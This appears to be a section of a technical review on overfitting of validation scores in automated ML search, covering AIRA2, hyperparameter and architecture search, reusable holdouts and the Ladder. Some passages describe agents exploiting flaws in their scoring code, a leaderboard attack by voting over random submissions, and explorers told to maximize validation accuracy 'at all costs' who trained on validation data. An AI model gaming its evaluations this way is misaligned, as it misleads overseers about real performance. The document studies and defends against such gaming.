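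Comparing whole agents adds more noise because the same agent can take a different path each time it attempts a competition. Toledo and colleagues found that agent rankings could easily change with only a few runs per competition. They recommend at least ten runs per competition, and preferably 20. When the budget is limited, they prefer running 22 competitions ten times each to running all 75 three times each, which takes about the same number of runs.

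Toledo and colleagues reported overfitting when they extended the search to 90 hours. The agents' validation results kept improving while their test results eventually fell. The best agent's medal rate reached about 53% and then declined.

### Fixed and hidden evaluation

Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), a team that included several of the same researchers, came to a different conclusion in *AIRA2*. They suspected that the agents' scores were unreliable. In the earlier system, each program measured its own validation score, on splits that could change between programs.

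The AIRA2 system divides the labeled data once, before the search begins. Agents train on 80%. A separate program scores every candidate on another 10% and gives the agents only the score, not the labels. The system uses the last 10% only to choose the final entry after the search.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested this protocol on 30 MLE-bench competitions, most of them harder than the earlier 22, with and without the new evaluation. They mainly report percentile rank, roughly the percentage of human entries that the agent beats, instead of medals.

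| Average percentile rank | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, hidden evaluation | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Self-reported scores | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Difference | 16.5 | 15.0 | 19.7 |

Progress stopped after the first day with self-reported scores, but results were still improving at 72 hours with the new protocol. The averages have standard errors of about 4 points, so the half-point fall in the second row is too small to be clear evidence of a decline.

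The differences above come from the paper's results table. In the text, Hambardzumyan and colleagues report smaller gains from a graph: 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72. The table and graph may cover different runs. The table's medal percentages are consistent with 90 runs with the protocol, as expected for 30 competitions and three seeds, but 101 runs without it. The table is the better source because it gives both averages and their standard errors, but both sets of figures support the same conclusion.

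### Was the earlier overfitting really noise?

Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that evaluation noise, not overfitting, caused the earlier decline. Their main evidence is a comparison between choosing the final entry on unseen data and choosing it on the data that guided the search. If the agents had overfitted their programs to the search data, choosing on unseen data should have given clearly better results. It made only a marginal difference, and test results kept rising even when the system chose on the search data.

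The timing also supports them. Adaptive overfitting builds up as a search reuses its scores, so the harm it does should start small and grow. But the protocol's benefit was already 16.5 points after three hours, about the same as after 24. Most of that benefit must therefore come from fixing something that harms a search early on. However, eight GPUs can test many candidates in three hours, so some overfitting could have built up by then.

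However, ordinary noise would not explain a decline. If candidates are of the same kind and their scores are equally noisy, testing more of them never makes the expected result worse. A decline requires some candidates with much larger errors than the rest. Hambardzumyan and colleagues found one in a competition to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. A program mixed up text labels and numbers, so its scoring function returned a perfect loss of zero whatever the model predicted. If a search accepts such a score, it will keep that program as its best forever. If 1% of candidates had a bug like this, a search would have a 63% chance of testing at least one in its first hundred candidates.

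Their term "evaluation noise" therefore covers two different problems. Luck in the splits averages out over more data or more splits. A scoring bug persists, so running the same program again with new seeds would give the same perfect score, but an independent scorer fixes the error immediately.

The experiment also made four changes to the protocol at once. It fixed the split, moved scoring out of the agents' control, hid the labels and set aside fresh data for the final choice. The comparison between seen and unseen data shows that the fresh data added little. The gain of 15 to 20 points came from the other three changes, but the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

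The comparison also does not rule out overfitting by the older agents. They had far more opportunity to fit the validation labels, because they had access to them and wrote the code that used them, while AIRA2's agents could learn about the scoring data only through a single number per candidate. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also do not rule out that true overfitting will appear as agents get more computing time. Separating the explanations would take runs that change one element at a time, such as an external scorer with shifting splits, or a fixed split that the agents still score themselves.

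## The record of hyperparameter search and neural architecture search

Researchers have published data from many thousands of runs of the older automated loops, which search without a language model. The data show how often selecting on a noisy score does real harm and which precautions reduce that harm.

*Hyperparameter search* chooses the settings that training does not learn, such as the learning rate. Random search draws them at random from allowed ranges. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to pick the next settings to try. *Neural architecture search* chooses the structure of a neural network, meaning its operations and the connections between them. *Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) divides the process into a space of allowed designs, a strategy for choosing among them and a method of estimating each design's quality.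 Autoresearch has the same parts. The agent supplies the strategy, and five minutes of training supply the estimate.

### Overfitting the selection score

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed that tuning can overfit a validation score just as training can overfit the training data. They generated a thousand artificial datasets of 64 examples each and tuned a classifier on each one to minimize its cross-validation error. On average, the cross-validation error fell throughout the tuning, but the true error fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, as the tuning began to fit chance patterns in the 64 examples.

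They then compared two versions of the classifier, which labels a new example by its similarity to the training examples, on 13 standard datasets. The simple version has one setting for how quickly similarity falls with distance, while the flexible version has a separate setting for each input feature. The flexible version is identical to the simple one when all these settings are equal, so with perfect tuning it could never do worse. In practice, it had a better selection score but a higher test error on eight of the 13 datasets. On a heart-disease dataset with 170 training examples and 13 features, its test error was 22.8%, against 16.7% for the simple version.

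Overfitting of this kind also distorts comparisons between methods. Some researchers tuned a classifier once on all their data, then cross-validated it with the chosen settings. Because every test example had influenced the tuning, the estimated error was too low on all 13 datasets, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points. The bias was largest on a breast-cancer dataset, where the error rates of three properly tuned and tested classifiers differed by only 0.22 points.

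A popular tuning shortcut also biased comparisons between classifiers. Researchers tuned hyperparameters on the first five of a hundred random splits of the data, then used the median value of each hyperparameter on every split. One classifier tuned this way looked significantly better than two rivals tuned afresh on each split, but the advantage disappeared when Cawley and Talbot tuned it afresh too. The shortcut helped unreliable tuning methods most, because taking a median hid their instability.

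The remedy is *nested cross-validation*. An outer loop divides the data into, say, ten parts and sets one aside. The entire search runs on the other nine, using an inner cross-validation to choose the settings, and the outer loop scores the winner on the part it set aside. After repeating this for all ten parts, it averages the ten scores. The search may choose different settings each time, so the average estimates how well the search procedure performs, not how well any one winner does.

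Nested cross-validation works well for small models, which a computer can tune in minutes. With ten outer folds, a two-day agent search would take 20 days, and the agent would have to start each fold's search without its notes from the others.

### How often tuning ends badly

Inflated scores don't lead to a bad choice if every configuration's score is inflated equally. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) therefore measure how much worse the choice itself becomes. They define *overtuning* as the true error of the current incumbent minus the lowest true error of any incumbent so far. To compare runs, they divide this difference by the largest improvement that any incumbent made over the starting configuration.

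Suppose successive incumbents have true errors of 20%, 16% and 17%. Overtuning is 1 point, and relative overtuning is 0.25 because the search gained 4 points and then lost 1. If the last incumbent had an error of 21%, relative overtuning would be 1.25, and the search would have ended with a worse configuration than its first incumbent.

Schneider and colleagues reanalyzed seven public collections of tuning runs, using random searches or simulating them from fixed grids of settings. About 60% of runs had no overtuning, and 70% lost less than a tenth of their best gain. In about 10%, relative overtuning exceeded 1, so the user would have done better to keep the starting configuration. One collection had almost no overtuning, while two others had some in more than half of their runs and severe overtuning in more than 15%.

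These percentages leave out the 38.5% of runs in which no incumbent improved test performance by at least 0.001 (on a scale from 0 to 1), because dividing by a number near zero gives meaningless ratios. A search with nothing to gain can still end worse than it started, so the true share of searches that did may not be 10%. Identifying the best past incumbent by its score on a finite test set also introduces a winner's curse, which makes overtuning look slightly larger than it is.

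Schneider and colleagues analyzed 14,400 random searches of 500 configurations each, all from one collection, to find out what influences overtuning. The odds of any overtuning were 47% lower with 5,000 examples than with 500, and 38% lower with five-fold cross-validation repeated five times than with a single validation split. The learning method had a larger effect, with the odds for CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, five times those for a simple linear model. Overtuning was also more common in longer searches, but this effect leveled off about three quarters of the way through.

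Some runs in the same collection drew a new validation split for every configuration. When the search evaluated each configuration on one split and scored models by how well they ranked positive examples above negative ones, drawing new splits lowered the odds of overtuning by 23% and led to better final choices, but it also raised the inflation of the winning score by 0.055 on a scale from 0 to 1. A likely explanation is that similar configurations share the luck of a fixed split, which can make a whole group of poor settings look good. New splits give each configuration its own luck, so the highest score is less reliable but the search is less likely to settle in a bad region. Across all metrics and validation schemes, however, new splits slightly increased overtuning.

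### Adaptive overfitting in Bayesian optimization

Random search can't adaptively overfit because it ignores past scores when it proposes a configuration, but Bayesian optimization uses them and can. Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn (2025) separated this overfitting from the winner's curse in *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*. They ran each search 100 times per dataset and averaged the inflation of all configurations proposed at the same step, whether or not they won. The winner's curse affects only selected configurations, so it doesn't enter this average. The average should stay near zero for random search. If it rises during Bayesian optimization, the later proposals are fitting the validation data.

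It rose significantly on 41 of 48 classification datasets, but on only three of 16 regression datasets. Each search tried 250 configurations. The accuracy of the winning configurations was inflated by an average of 3.3 points on datasets with two classes and 2.9 points on those with more.

Most of this inflation was probably still the winner's curse. With 500 validation examples from a dataset of adults' incomes, the last proposals were inflated by about 0.8 points and the winner by 2.2. As the validation set grew, inflation fell faster for random search's winners than for Bayesian optimization's. Bayesian optimization's winner was 1.1 times as inflated as random search's with 100 validation examples and 3.3 times as inflated with 5,000, though both winners were much less inflated with the larger set.

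Despite this, Bayesian optimization chose better configurations than random search. Schneider and colleagues found something similar with two Bayesian optimizers. Both overtuned slightly more often than random search but by smaller amounts, and one made significantly better final choices. The benefits of using past scores therefore outweighed the harms in these searches.

Reducing the inflation of validation scores can make the result worse. Schröder's 2024 thesis, *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, tested a version of Bayesian optimization that limits what the search can learn from validation scores. Overfitting fell by 12%, but the chosen configurations performed 0.3% worse on new data.

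### Architecture search and random baselines

A different problem in architecture search was that researchers often could not tell whether the search had contributed anything. Most methods look for a small building block, called a cell, and stack copies of it into a full network. The earliest ones trained every candidate fully, which took 2,000 GPU-days or more. Later methods cut this to a few days, and papers on them reported that they easily beat random search.

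Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, noticed that the random searches in those comparisons were very small. The paper that introduced DARTS, a leading method, had tried eight random designs on one benchmark and 24 on the other. Li and Talwalkar gave random search about as much computation as DARTS and added early stopping, which trains many designs briefly, gives the best quarter four times as much training, and repeats. This let random search try more than 300 designs on the first benchmark and 700 on the second.

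The benchmarks were Penn Treebank, which is scored by perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word), and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Lower scores are better on both.

| Method | Penn Treebank perplexity | CIFAR-10 average error |
|---|---|---|
| Random search, as published with DARTS | 59.4 | 3.29% |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03% |
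| DARTS, as published | 55.7 | 2.76% |
| Random search with weight sharing | 55.5 | 2.85% |

Comparing the methods on a fair budget removed most of DARTS's apparent advantage on Penn Treebank and about half of it on CIFAR-10. The method in the last row picks designs at random and scores them with weight sharing, a low-compute technique that DARTS also uses.

The results in the last row are less reliable than they look. When Li and Talwalkar repeated the search with new seeds, perplexity rose from 55.5 to 56.5, worse than random search with early stopping. On CIFAR-10, six runs gave errors from 2.85% to 3.00%, averaging 2.92%, and the table gives the lowest. Li and Talwalkar also report that their CIFAR-10 search scored its candidates on the test set, which probably makes its errors look slightly too low.

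Other researchers could not have made such checks on most published results. Li and Talwalkar examined 12 architecture-search papers from three leading conferences. Six had released their search code, but none had published the random seeds, so nobody could reproduce any of the results exactly.

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, used an even simpler baseline, the average performance of random designs with no selection among them. They tested eight search methods on five image datasets and trained the random designs with the same recipe as the chosen ones. The chosen designs did worse than the random average in 13 of the 40 comparisons. On CIFAR-10, the largest gain from searching was 0.69 points.

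The training recipe mattered far more. Techniques such as altered copies of the training images, longer training and wider networks raised the accuracy of random designs by more than 3 points. With the best recipe, the best of eight random designs reached 98.15%, only 0.25 points below the record at the time. A gain credited to a new search method could therefore have come from a better recipe introduced in the same paper.

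The designs available to a search also differed little in accuracy. Yang and colleagues fully trained 214 random designs from the space that DARTS searches. Accuracy averaged 97.03%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and the worst design reached 96.18%. Retraining 32 designs with another seed changed their accuracy by 0.13 points on average, which implies noise of about 0.12 points per run. The formula for the winner's curse implies that fully training a hundred random designs and keeping the best would give a true gain of only about 0.4 points over the average design.

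### Cheap scores and full training

Fully training one network design on CIFAR-10 took about four hours in Li and Talwalkar's comparison. Early stopping reduced the average time per design to 19 minutes, and weight sharing reduced it to less than one minute. Both shortcuts can rank designs differently from full training.

Short training favors designs that learn quickly. Li and Talwalkar retrained the winners of four DARTS searches and compared their test errors after 100 and 600 epochs (passes through the training data).

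| Design | Error after 100 epochs | Error after 600 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7.51% | 3.05% |
| B | 7.63% | 2.92% |
| C | 7.67% | 2.77% |
| D | 8.38% | 3.00% |

The design that led after 100 epochs finished last of the four. The original DARTS procedure would have selected it, because that procedure chose its final design after 100 epochs. Some of the change in ranking may be luck, since separate runs of design C had a standard deviation of 0.12 points.

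Weight sharing trains one large network that contains every candidate design. At each training step, the program activates one design and updates only that design's weights. To score a design later, the program measures its accuracy with the shared weights, without further training. These weights are a compromise among thousands of designs, so a design's score depends partly on how well they happen to suit it. *Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* (2020) reported that these scores correlated with the results of full training, but that the top-scoring design typically ranked only 15th to 19th by those results.

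Kendall's tau, a common measure of agreement between two rankings, is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. *SGAS* (2019) reports that the agreement between search scores and final results is usually low. Even full training doesn't give perfect agreement. When Yang and colleagues changed only the seed, tau was 0.48, so the two rankings agreed on 74% of pairs. When they changed the number of stacked cells, as many methods do between the search and the final training, tau was 0.54, and some designs moved by up to 18 places out of 32.

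Short training ranks candidates more accurately when they differ more. *Template-Based Automatic Search of Compact Semantic Segmentation Architectures* (2019) compared short and longer training of networks that label every pixel of an image. The rank correlation (on a different scale from tau) was 0.90 for 20 random designs and 0.73 for 20 designs chosen by a trained search program. A lower correlation would be expected if the chosen designs were more alike, since small errors can then change their order. A score from short training may therefore be good enough to reject bad candidates but too crude to pick the best of the good ones.

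Current methods use low-compute scores mainly for that first screening. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) trains each candidate for 30% of its planned epochs, then fully trains the best eight and chooses among those. *Low-Rank Weight Sharing for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) also ranks its candidates again, independently of the shared weights, before training the final one.

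### Which remedies worked

Random baselines were the easiest remedy to apply and probably the most effective. The survey *Weight-Sharing Neural Architecture Search* reports that by 2020 they were widely used to test search efficiency. They can show that a search adds little, but they don't improve its choices.

Tabular benchmarks reduced the computation needed for experiments. Their creators train every design in a small space once and publish the results, so a simulated search only has to look up each score. As *NAS-Bench-Suite* (2022) points out, such a search can run on an ordinary processor instead of a GPU cluster, which makes it easy to repeat with hundreds of seeds. But the tables mostly cover image classifiers built from cells, and Jeong and colleagues argue that the tables kept most later research in that narrow setting. White, Safari and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Architecture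 Search*, count more than 1,000 papers on the subject since 2020, so many methods may have competed on the same few tables.

Researchers still do not routinely repeat searches with several seeds when each search takes a lot of compute. Jeong and colleagues report their main results from a single run per task with seed 42, although they ran ten seeds on six of the 17 tasks. Some of their gains are too small for one run to establish, such as a fall in error from 3.54% to 3.53%.

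Setting aside extra data for the final choice leaves less for the search. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2018 study of 118 datasets in which a separate selection set made the final models worse for this reason. In AIRA2, using fresh data for the final choice helped only marginally. More validation data and repeated cross-validation have the best record in hyperparameter search.

### What changes with language-model agents

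A classical search chooses from a list of options that a human wrote. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) describes such predefined spaces as the main limit of earlier automated machine learning. An agent that edits code is not restricted to a list, so it can find improvements that nobody anticipated, but it can also do more damage. In the DARTS space, the worst of 214 designs was less than 1.4 points below the best, so even a careless choice made little difference. Arbitrary code has no such limit on how badly it can perform.

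*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) compared classical optimizers with language-model agents on autoresearch, using the same computing budget. When both chose from a fixed list of settings, the classical optimizers consistently beat the agents. Letting the agents edit the code narrowed the gap but didn't close it, even with leading models of early 2026. The agents had trouble keeping track of what earlier trials had shown, while the classical methods lacked knowledge of the field. A hybrid of the two did best.

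That knowledge can make an agent's first proposals much better than random ones. In the study by Jeong and colleagues, a language model wrote its own network designs, and the best of them beat the best published baseline on 10 of 17 tasks. The model is less likely to have relied on remembered solutions on seven of the tasks, where the researchers hid the subject and the model identified it from the data only once. Its designs had an average error of 14.1% on those seven tasks, compared with 15.0% for the best of six conventional methods on each task.

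An agent may beat random search entirely because prior knowledge gives it good first guesses, even if the scores it collects afterward add nothing. A better baseline would be the same agent proposing the same number of candidates without seeing any scores.

Finally, an agent may be able to read the code that scores it, find a flaw, and write a candidate that exploits the flaw on the first try. A hyperparameter optimizer submits settings and receives a number, so it can exploit a flaw only by happening to try settings that trigger it.

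## Reusing the same evaluation data many times

A loop can score many candidates on one selection set with little harm if the whole list is fixed before any scores are seen. With normally distributed errors, the largest error among ten thousand candidates is only about 50% larger than among a hundred. But an agent writes each candidate after reading the scores of earlier ones. It can combine small chance gains from many candidates into one, and the resulting adaptive overfitting can be many times larger than the winner's curse.

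### An attack that needs no model

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on a competition leaderboard that shows how large the effect can get. Entrants submit a yes-or-no label for each item, and the leaderboard shows each entry's accuracy on n of the items. The attacker has no model and never looks at the items.

1. Submit k lists of random labels. Each is right on about half of the items, give or take some luck.
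2. Keep the lists that scored above 50%.
3. Build a final list by giving each item the label that most of the kept lists gave it.

A random list's accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n, and the kept lists beat 50% by 0.4/√n on average. On 5,000 items, a kept list is therefore right about 50.6% of the time. One such list is worthless, but about k/2 of them vote on every item, and their small advantages add up faster than their random errors. As long as k is well below n, the measured accuracy of the final list is approximately

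0.5 + 0.23 · √(k/n)

The same vote is right half the time on items outside the scored set, so the whole gain is false. The table compares this gain with the false gain from submitting the best single random list (in percentage points, from the full normal calculation).

| Random lists | Best single list, 5,000 items | Vote, 5,000 items | Best single list, 50,000 items | Vote, 50,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
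| 100 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 10.0 | 0.7 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 28.8 | 0.9 | 10.0 |

Ten times as many submissions add at most half a point to the false gain from the best single list, but roughly triple the false gain from the vote. Ten times as many items cut both to about a third. To keep the false gain constant, the number of items n must grow in proportion to the number of submissions k for the vote, but only in proportion to ln k for the best single list.

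Only the final submission uses earlier scores, so a single adaptive step causes all the overfitting. Rounding the published scores would hardly help, because the attacker only needs to know whether each list scored above 50%.

Something similar can happen without bad intent. Suppose an agent tries 200 small changes that each flip a few answers but do nothing on average. If it keeps the ones that raised the score and combines them, the combined score includes a little luck from each, just as the vote's score does.

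### Safeguards that limit what scores reveal

Both of the best-known defenses let people keep asking questions about the same data but limit what they learn from the answers.

*The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork et al., 2015) splits the data in two. Analysts may study one part, here called the open set, as much as they like. They can access the other part, the holdout, only through a program that answers questions such as "how accurate is this model?"

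1. It computes the answer on both sets.
2. It compares the difference between the two answers with a threshold, adding a little random noise to the comparison.
3. If the difference is below the threshold, it returns the answer from the open set. The analyst could have computed that answer anyway, so it reveals almost nothing about the holdout.
4. If the difference is above the threshold, the analyst has overfitted the open set. The program returns the holdout answer with some noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

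The noise provides *differential privacy*, which means that replacing any single holdout item would barely change the probability of any answer. Results that hardly depend on any one item can't fit the quirks of the holdout set. The required holdout size grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, but roughly with the square root of the budget for step 4. Analysts can therefore ask a huge number of questions if they seldom overfit.

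In a research loop, a second validation set would work better as the open set than the training data. A neural network that has memorized its training data scores close to 100% on them, so nearly every question would use up budget. With a second validation set, the agent could search freely, and the guarded holdout would reveal new information only when a candidate had overfitted that set.

Blum and Hardt's own defense, the Ladder, needs only one evaluation set. It stores the best score so far. If a new submission beats that score by a fixed margin, the Ladder rounds the new score, stores it and returns it. Otherwise it returns the stored score again.

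This stops the random-label attack because the attacker no longer learns which lists scored above half. The t-th random list has a 1 in t chance of being the best so far, so a thousand lists produce only seven or eight new best scores, even without a margin. Combining those few lists gains little more than submitting the best one. Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the published best score grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. However, the error shrinks only with the cube root of n, so the guarantee is weak for a set of a few thousand items.

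Greedy acceptance resembles the Ladder because both replace the incumbent only when a candidate beats it. But in autoresearch the agent also reads the exact score of every failed experiment and can use those scores to decide what to try next.

### Why long-used benchmarks held up

Researchers have reused the same public test sets for years without these defenses, with surprisingly little damage. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) followed the original procedures to collect new test images for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a larger photograph benchmark. Existing models scored 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet images.

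These drops probably occurred because the new images were a little harder, not because models had overfitted to the old ones. If years of tuning had caused overfitting, the models with the highest old scores should have lost the most. Instead, they generally stayed ahead, and a one-point lead on the old test typically became a slightly larger lead on the new one. The old scores overestimated performance on new images, but comparisons between models remained sound.

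Entrants in Kaggle competitions see their scores on a public leaderboard throughout the competition, but the final ranking is based on separate data. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) compared the two sets of scores across more than a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Researchers have proposed several reasons why reusing a test set may cause less overfitting than the worst case. Mania and colleagues (2019) point out that the models people submit make largely the same predictions. When two models agree on most items, chance tends to raise or lower their scores together, so testing a thousand similar models gives far fewer chances to overfit than testing a thousand random lists of predictions. Feldman and colleagues (2019) show that deliberate attempts to overfit a test set are less effective when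 it has many classes, because a random guess among a thousand labels is rarely right and reveals little. Zrnic and Hardt (2019) model analysts who react mainly to their most recent results and therefore overfit much less than an attacker who combines all of them.

Arora and Zhang (2021) offer an explanation based on description length. They imagine a referee who knows the field but has seen nothing produced since the benchmark appeared. If a researcher can explain a model to this referee in a few words, the model can't contain much information about the test items. Most successful models are combinations of familiar choices, such as a type of network and a training schedule, so their descriptions should be short.

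### Reproducing a search from 32 tokens

Language models make it possible to test that idea because a fresh copy, unlike a human researcher, has no memory of earlier runs. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) used this in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* to measure how much information a search needs to pass on. They gave three instances of Anthropic's Claude Opus separate roles. The *explorer* ran a loop modeled on autoresearch and received a validation score for each model it trained. The *compressor* read the explorer's log and summarized the winning strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens. The *reproducer* had to rebuild the model from only this summary, the training data and some starter code.

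The reproducer had no access to the validation data, the explorer's code or its log. The software around the agents enforced these limits, so the experiment did not rely on the agents obeying them. The explorer's instructions were neutral: "Try a range of approaches. Let the metric decide."

The eight datasets were for predicting incomes from census records, classifying synthetic gene-expression data, judging the sentiment of sentences, recognizing images in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, modeling text, generating images and predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. The validation sets contained 5,000 to 50,000 items, or 5 million tokens for the text model. Each validation set had a matching audit set that no agent saw.

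Bertran and colleagues call each new best validation score a *checkpoint*. The explorers' searches, some several hundred experiments long, produced 41 checkpoints. At 38 of them, reproducers given a 32-token summary scored no more than 5% below the explorer on validation. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, where the summary left out necessary details. Reproducers given an empty summary only reached the level of the explorer's first attempt, so the summaries carried useful information.

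For the text model, a few tokens conveyed a lot. The explorer had made about 30 choices that differed from the defaults, and the compressor wrote them in shorthand, such as "12L d768" for 12 layers with a width of 768. Five reproducers tried each length of summary. Performance held steady down to 16 tokens but fell sharply at 8, when the batch size and two details of the network no longer fit in the summary.

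The 5% allowance makes the count of 38 less informative about small gains. On CIFAR-10, the explorer's final accuracy was about 94%, so the allowance was about 4.7 points. A reproducer could lose the last several improvements and still count as a match. Most reproduced scores, however, were equal to the explorer's or slightly below. The explorer's validation and audit scores also stayed close on all eight datasets, which is more direct evidence against overfitting.

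Bertran and colleagues then used a stricter version of the Ladder, in which the explorer learned only whether each model beat the best so far. On all eight datasets, it did as well on the audit set as the explorer that saw exact scores, or slightly better. Most of the useful information was apparently in large differences between strategies, which a yes or no is enough to reveal. These comparisons used three runs of each kind per dataset, so they could have missed a small drop in performance.

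### What the one-bit bound can certify

One-bit feedback also allows a statistical guarantee. Once the training data and random seeds are given, the explorer's next step depends only on the answers it has received. Each possible sequence of answers therefore leads to one particular model, and the list of these models, though very long, is fixed before the first validation score. A guarantee that holds for every model on the list at once also holds for whichever model the explorer reaches, however it adapts.

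To find the length of the list, suppose that a search tests at most 50 models and stops after seven improvements. The first model always counts as an improvement because there is no earlier model to beat. The number of sequences that could lead to the j-th improvement is then the number of ways to place the j − 1 improvements after the first among the remaining 49 positions. There is one sequence for the first improvement and 13,983,816 for the seventh.

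For any single model on the list, *Hoeffding's inequality* gives a limit on bad luck. The probability that its accuracy on n independent items misses the true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). Adding this probability over all N possible sequences, and allowing a total error probability of 5% split equally among the seven improvements, gives

ε = √( ln(2N · 7 / 0.05) / 2n )

With n = 5,000, this is 2.4 points at the first improvement (√(5.63 / 10,000)) and 4.7 points at the seventh (√(22.09 / 10,000)).

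A gain is certain by this standard only if the two intervals don't overlap. To meet it, the seventh incumbent must measure at least 7.1 points better than the first, or more than 9.2 points better than the sixth to certify the last step alone. Most changes that research loops accept produce far smaller gains. Reducing the seventh interval from 4.7 points to 0.5 would take about 440,000 items.

Bertran and colleagues also derive a tighter version for accuracies far from 50%, where scores vary less. On CIFAR-10, it puts the final model's true accuracy between 2.5 points below and 2.0 points above its measured accuracy. Across the five classification datasets, the intervals extended about 0.6 to 2.5 points from the measured score. Validation and audit accuracy differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points, within the intervals on all five datasets. The intervals were narrow enough to certify progress from early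 checkpoints to the best later ones, but a one-point gain on 5,000 items would still be in doubt. An interval for the difference between two models could be narrower, because similar models share much of their sampling error and it cancels when their scores are subtracted.

The guarantee weakens as searches get longer. The H100 session of autoresearch ran 126 experiments and kept 23. A one-bit search of that length on 5,000 items would have an interval of 7.9 points at its last improvement. The designer must also choose the limits before the run, since choosing them afterward to improve the bound would invalidate it. The formula doesn't cover val_bpb, which has no upper limit and is computed from neighboring tokens that are not independent.

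The 32-token summaries provide almost no formal guarantee. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows so many possible summaries that the same calculation gives an interval of 20 points on 5,000 items. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that this bound is loose because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely. The bound also applies only to the reproducer's model. A successful reproduction is good evidence that the explorer's strategy was simple, but it doesn't certify the explorer's score.

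Both methods also assume that the agent has no prior knowledge of the validation data. A language model that had memorized a public dataset during training could bypass the limits. Bertran and colleagues think memorization is unlikely to explain their results, because the explorers needed many experiments to improve and the reproducers failed when summaries became too short. They recommend testing on data collected after the model's training. Memorization is also an unlikely explanation for the gene-expression results, because those data were synthetic.

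### Agents told to exploit the validation data

If a gain comes from quirks of the validation set, it should disappear when a reproducer works without that set. To test this, Bertran and colleagues gave explorers the validation examples themselves and told them to "maximize validation accuracy at all costs". For several tasks, they also made overfitting easier by using smaller validation sets or deliberately wrong labels.

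The explorers often trained on the validation examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the audit score. Fresh reproducers then tried to match each checkpoint from a 128-token summary. They fell more than 5% short at all 38 overfitted checkpoints and at six of the other 64.

That is a good result for such a simple check, but training on the answers is an extreme case. Ordinary adaptive overfitting might inflate a score by only one or two points, which is too little to detect with a 5% allowance. A lucky random seed would also pass the check, because "seed 417" fits easily into a summary.

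The six false alarms would matter more in everyday use, where overfitting may be rarer. In the experiment, 37% of checkpoints were overfitted, and 38 of the 44 alarms were correct. If only 1% were overfitted and the false-alarm rate stayed at 9%, about nine in ten alarms would be false. Failure to reproduce would therefore be a reason to investigate rather than proof of overfitting, since a real improvement may need a longer description.

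### Small selection sets

Hu and Tang obtained very different results from loops in which a small Qwen model rewrites its own instructions. They wrote down their hypotheses before the main study, which used eight seeds for each of four combinations of model and task. Each loop used the same selection items in every generation. The failed examples shown to the model came from separate data, so changing the size of the selection set did not change what the model saw.

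With 16 selection items, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on those items than on the audit set. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On Banking77, loops with 16 items raised the score on those items by an average of 12.5 points, but accuracy on the audit set ended 0.6 points below that of the original instruction, a difference small enough to be chance.

Larger selection sets led to better instructions on TREC but made no clear difference on GSM8K. On TREC, going from 16 to 256 items raised the real gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller model and from 14.0 to 20.4 for the larger one. On GSM8K, no version of the loop gained more than 3.1 points.

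The inflation rose over the first few generations and then largely leveled off, even though every accepted change brings some new luck. Hu and Tang suggest a mechanism they call *lock-in*. Suppose luck has made the incumbent's score 10 points too high, and a new candidate is truly 4 points better but has had no luck. The candidate will score 6 points lower, and the loop will reject it. Later candidates have to beat the incumbent's past luck as well as its true performance.

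The hidden margin shrinks if candidates share the incumbent's luck, as small variations on it usually do. The margin can also help when most proposals are harmful, because a higher bar keeps more of them out. A loop that reuses its items may therefore avoid the steady decline that can occur when a greedy loop draws fresh items each time. However, the loop that reuses items also rejects real improvements and may keep an instruction that it chose partly by luck.

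The data fit this account but don't prove it, because Hu and Tang did not isolate lock-in from other possible causes. With 16 items, the measured gains of changes accepted over an already selected incumbent were too high by 5.2 points on average. Hu and Tang's model predicted 9.7 points for fresh items, where earlier selection has not inflated the incumbent's score. With 256 items, the observed excess was 0.5 points and the predicted excess was 1.1. In one small test with three seeds, drawing new selection items in every generation removed the inflation in the incumbent's score but did not improve the final result.

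The same problem affected widely used prompt optimizers. GEPA studies a program's failures, proposes new instructions and returns the program with the best score on a validation set that it reuses throughout. With 16 validation items and a budget of 1,000 evaluations, its own scores implied a gain of 38.8 points on TREC, where the real gain was 19.2, and of 18.8 points on Banking77, where it was 1.2. With 256 items, the implied and real gains differed by at most 3 points. (GEPA's published results come from separate test sets, so this does not affect them.)

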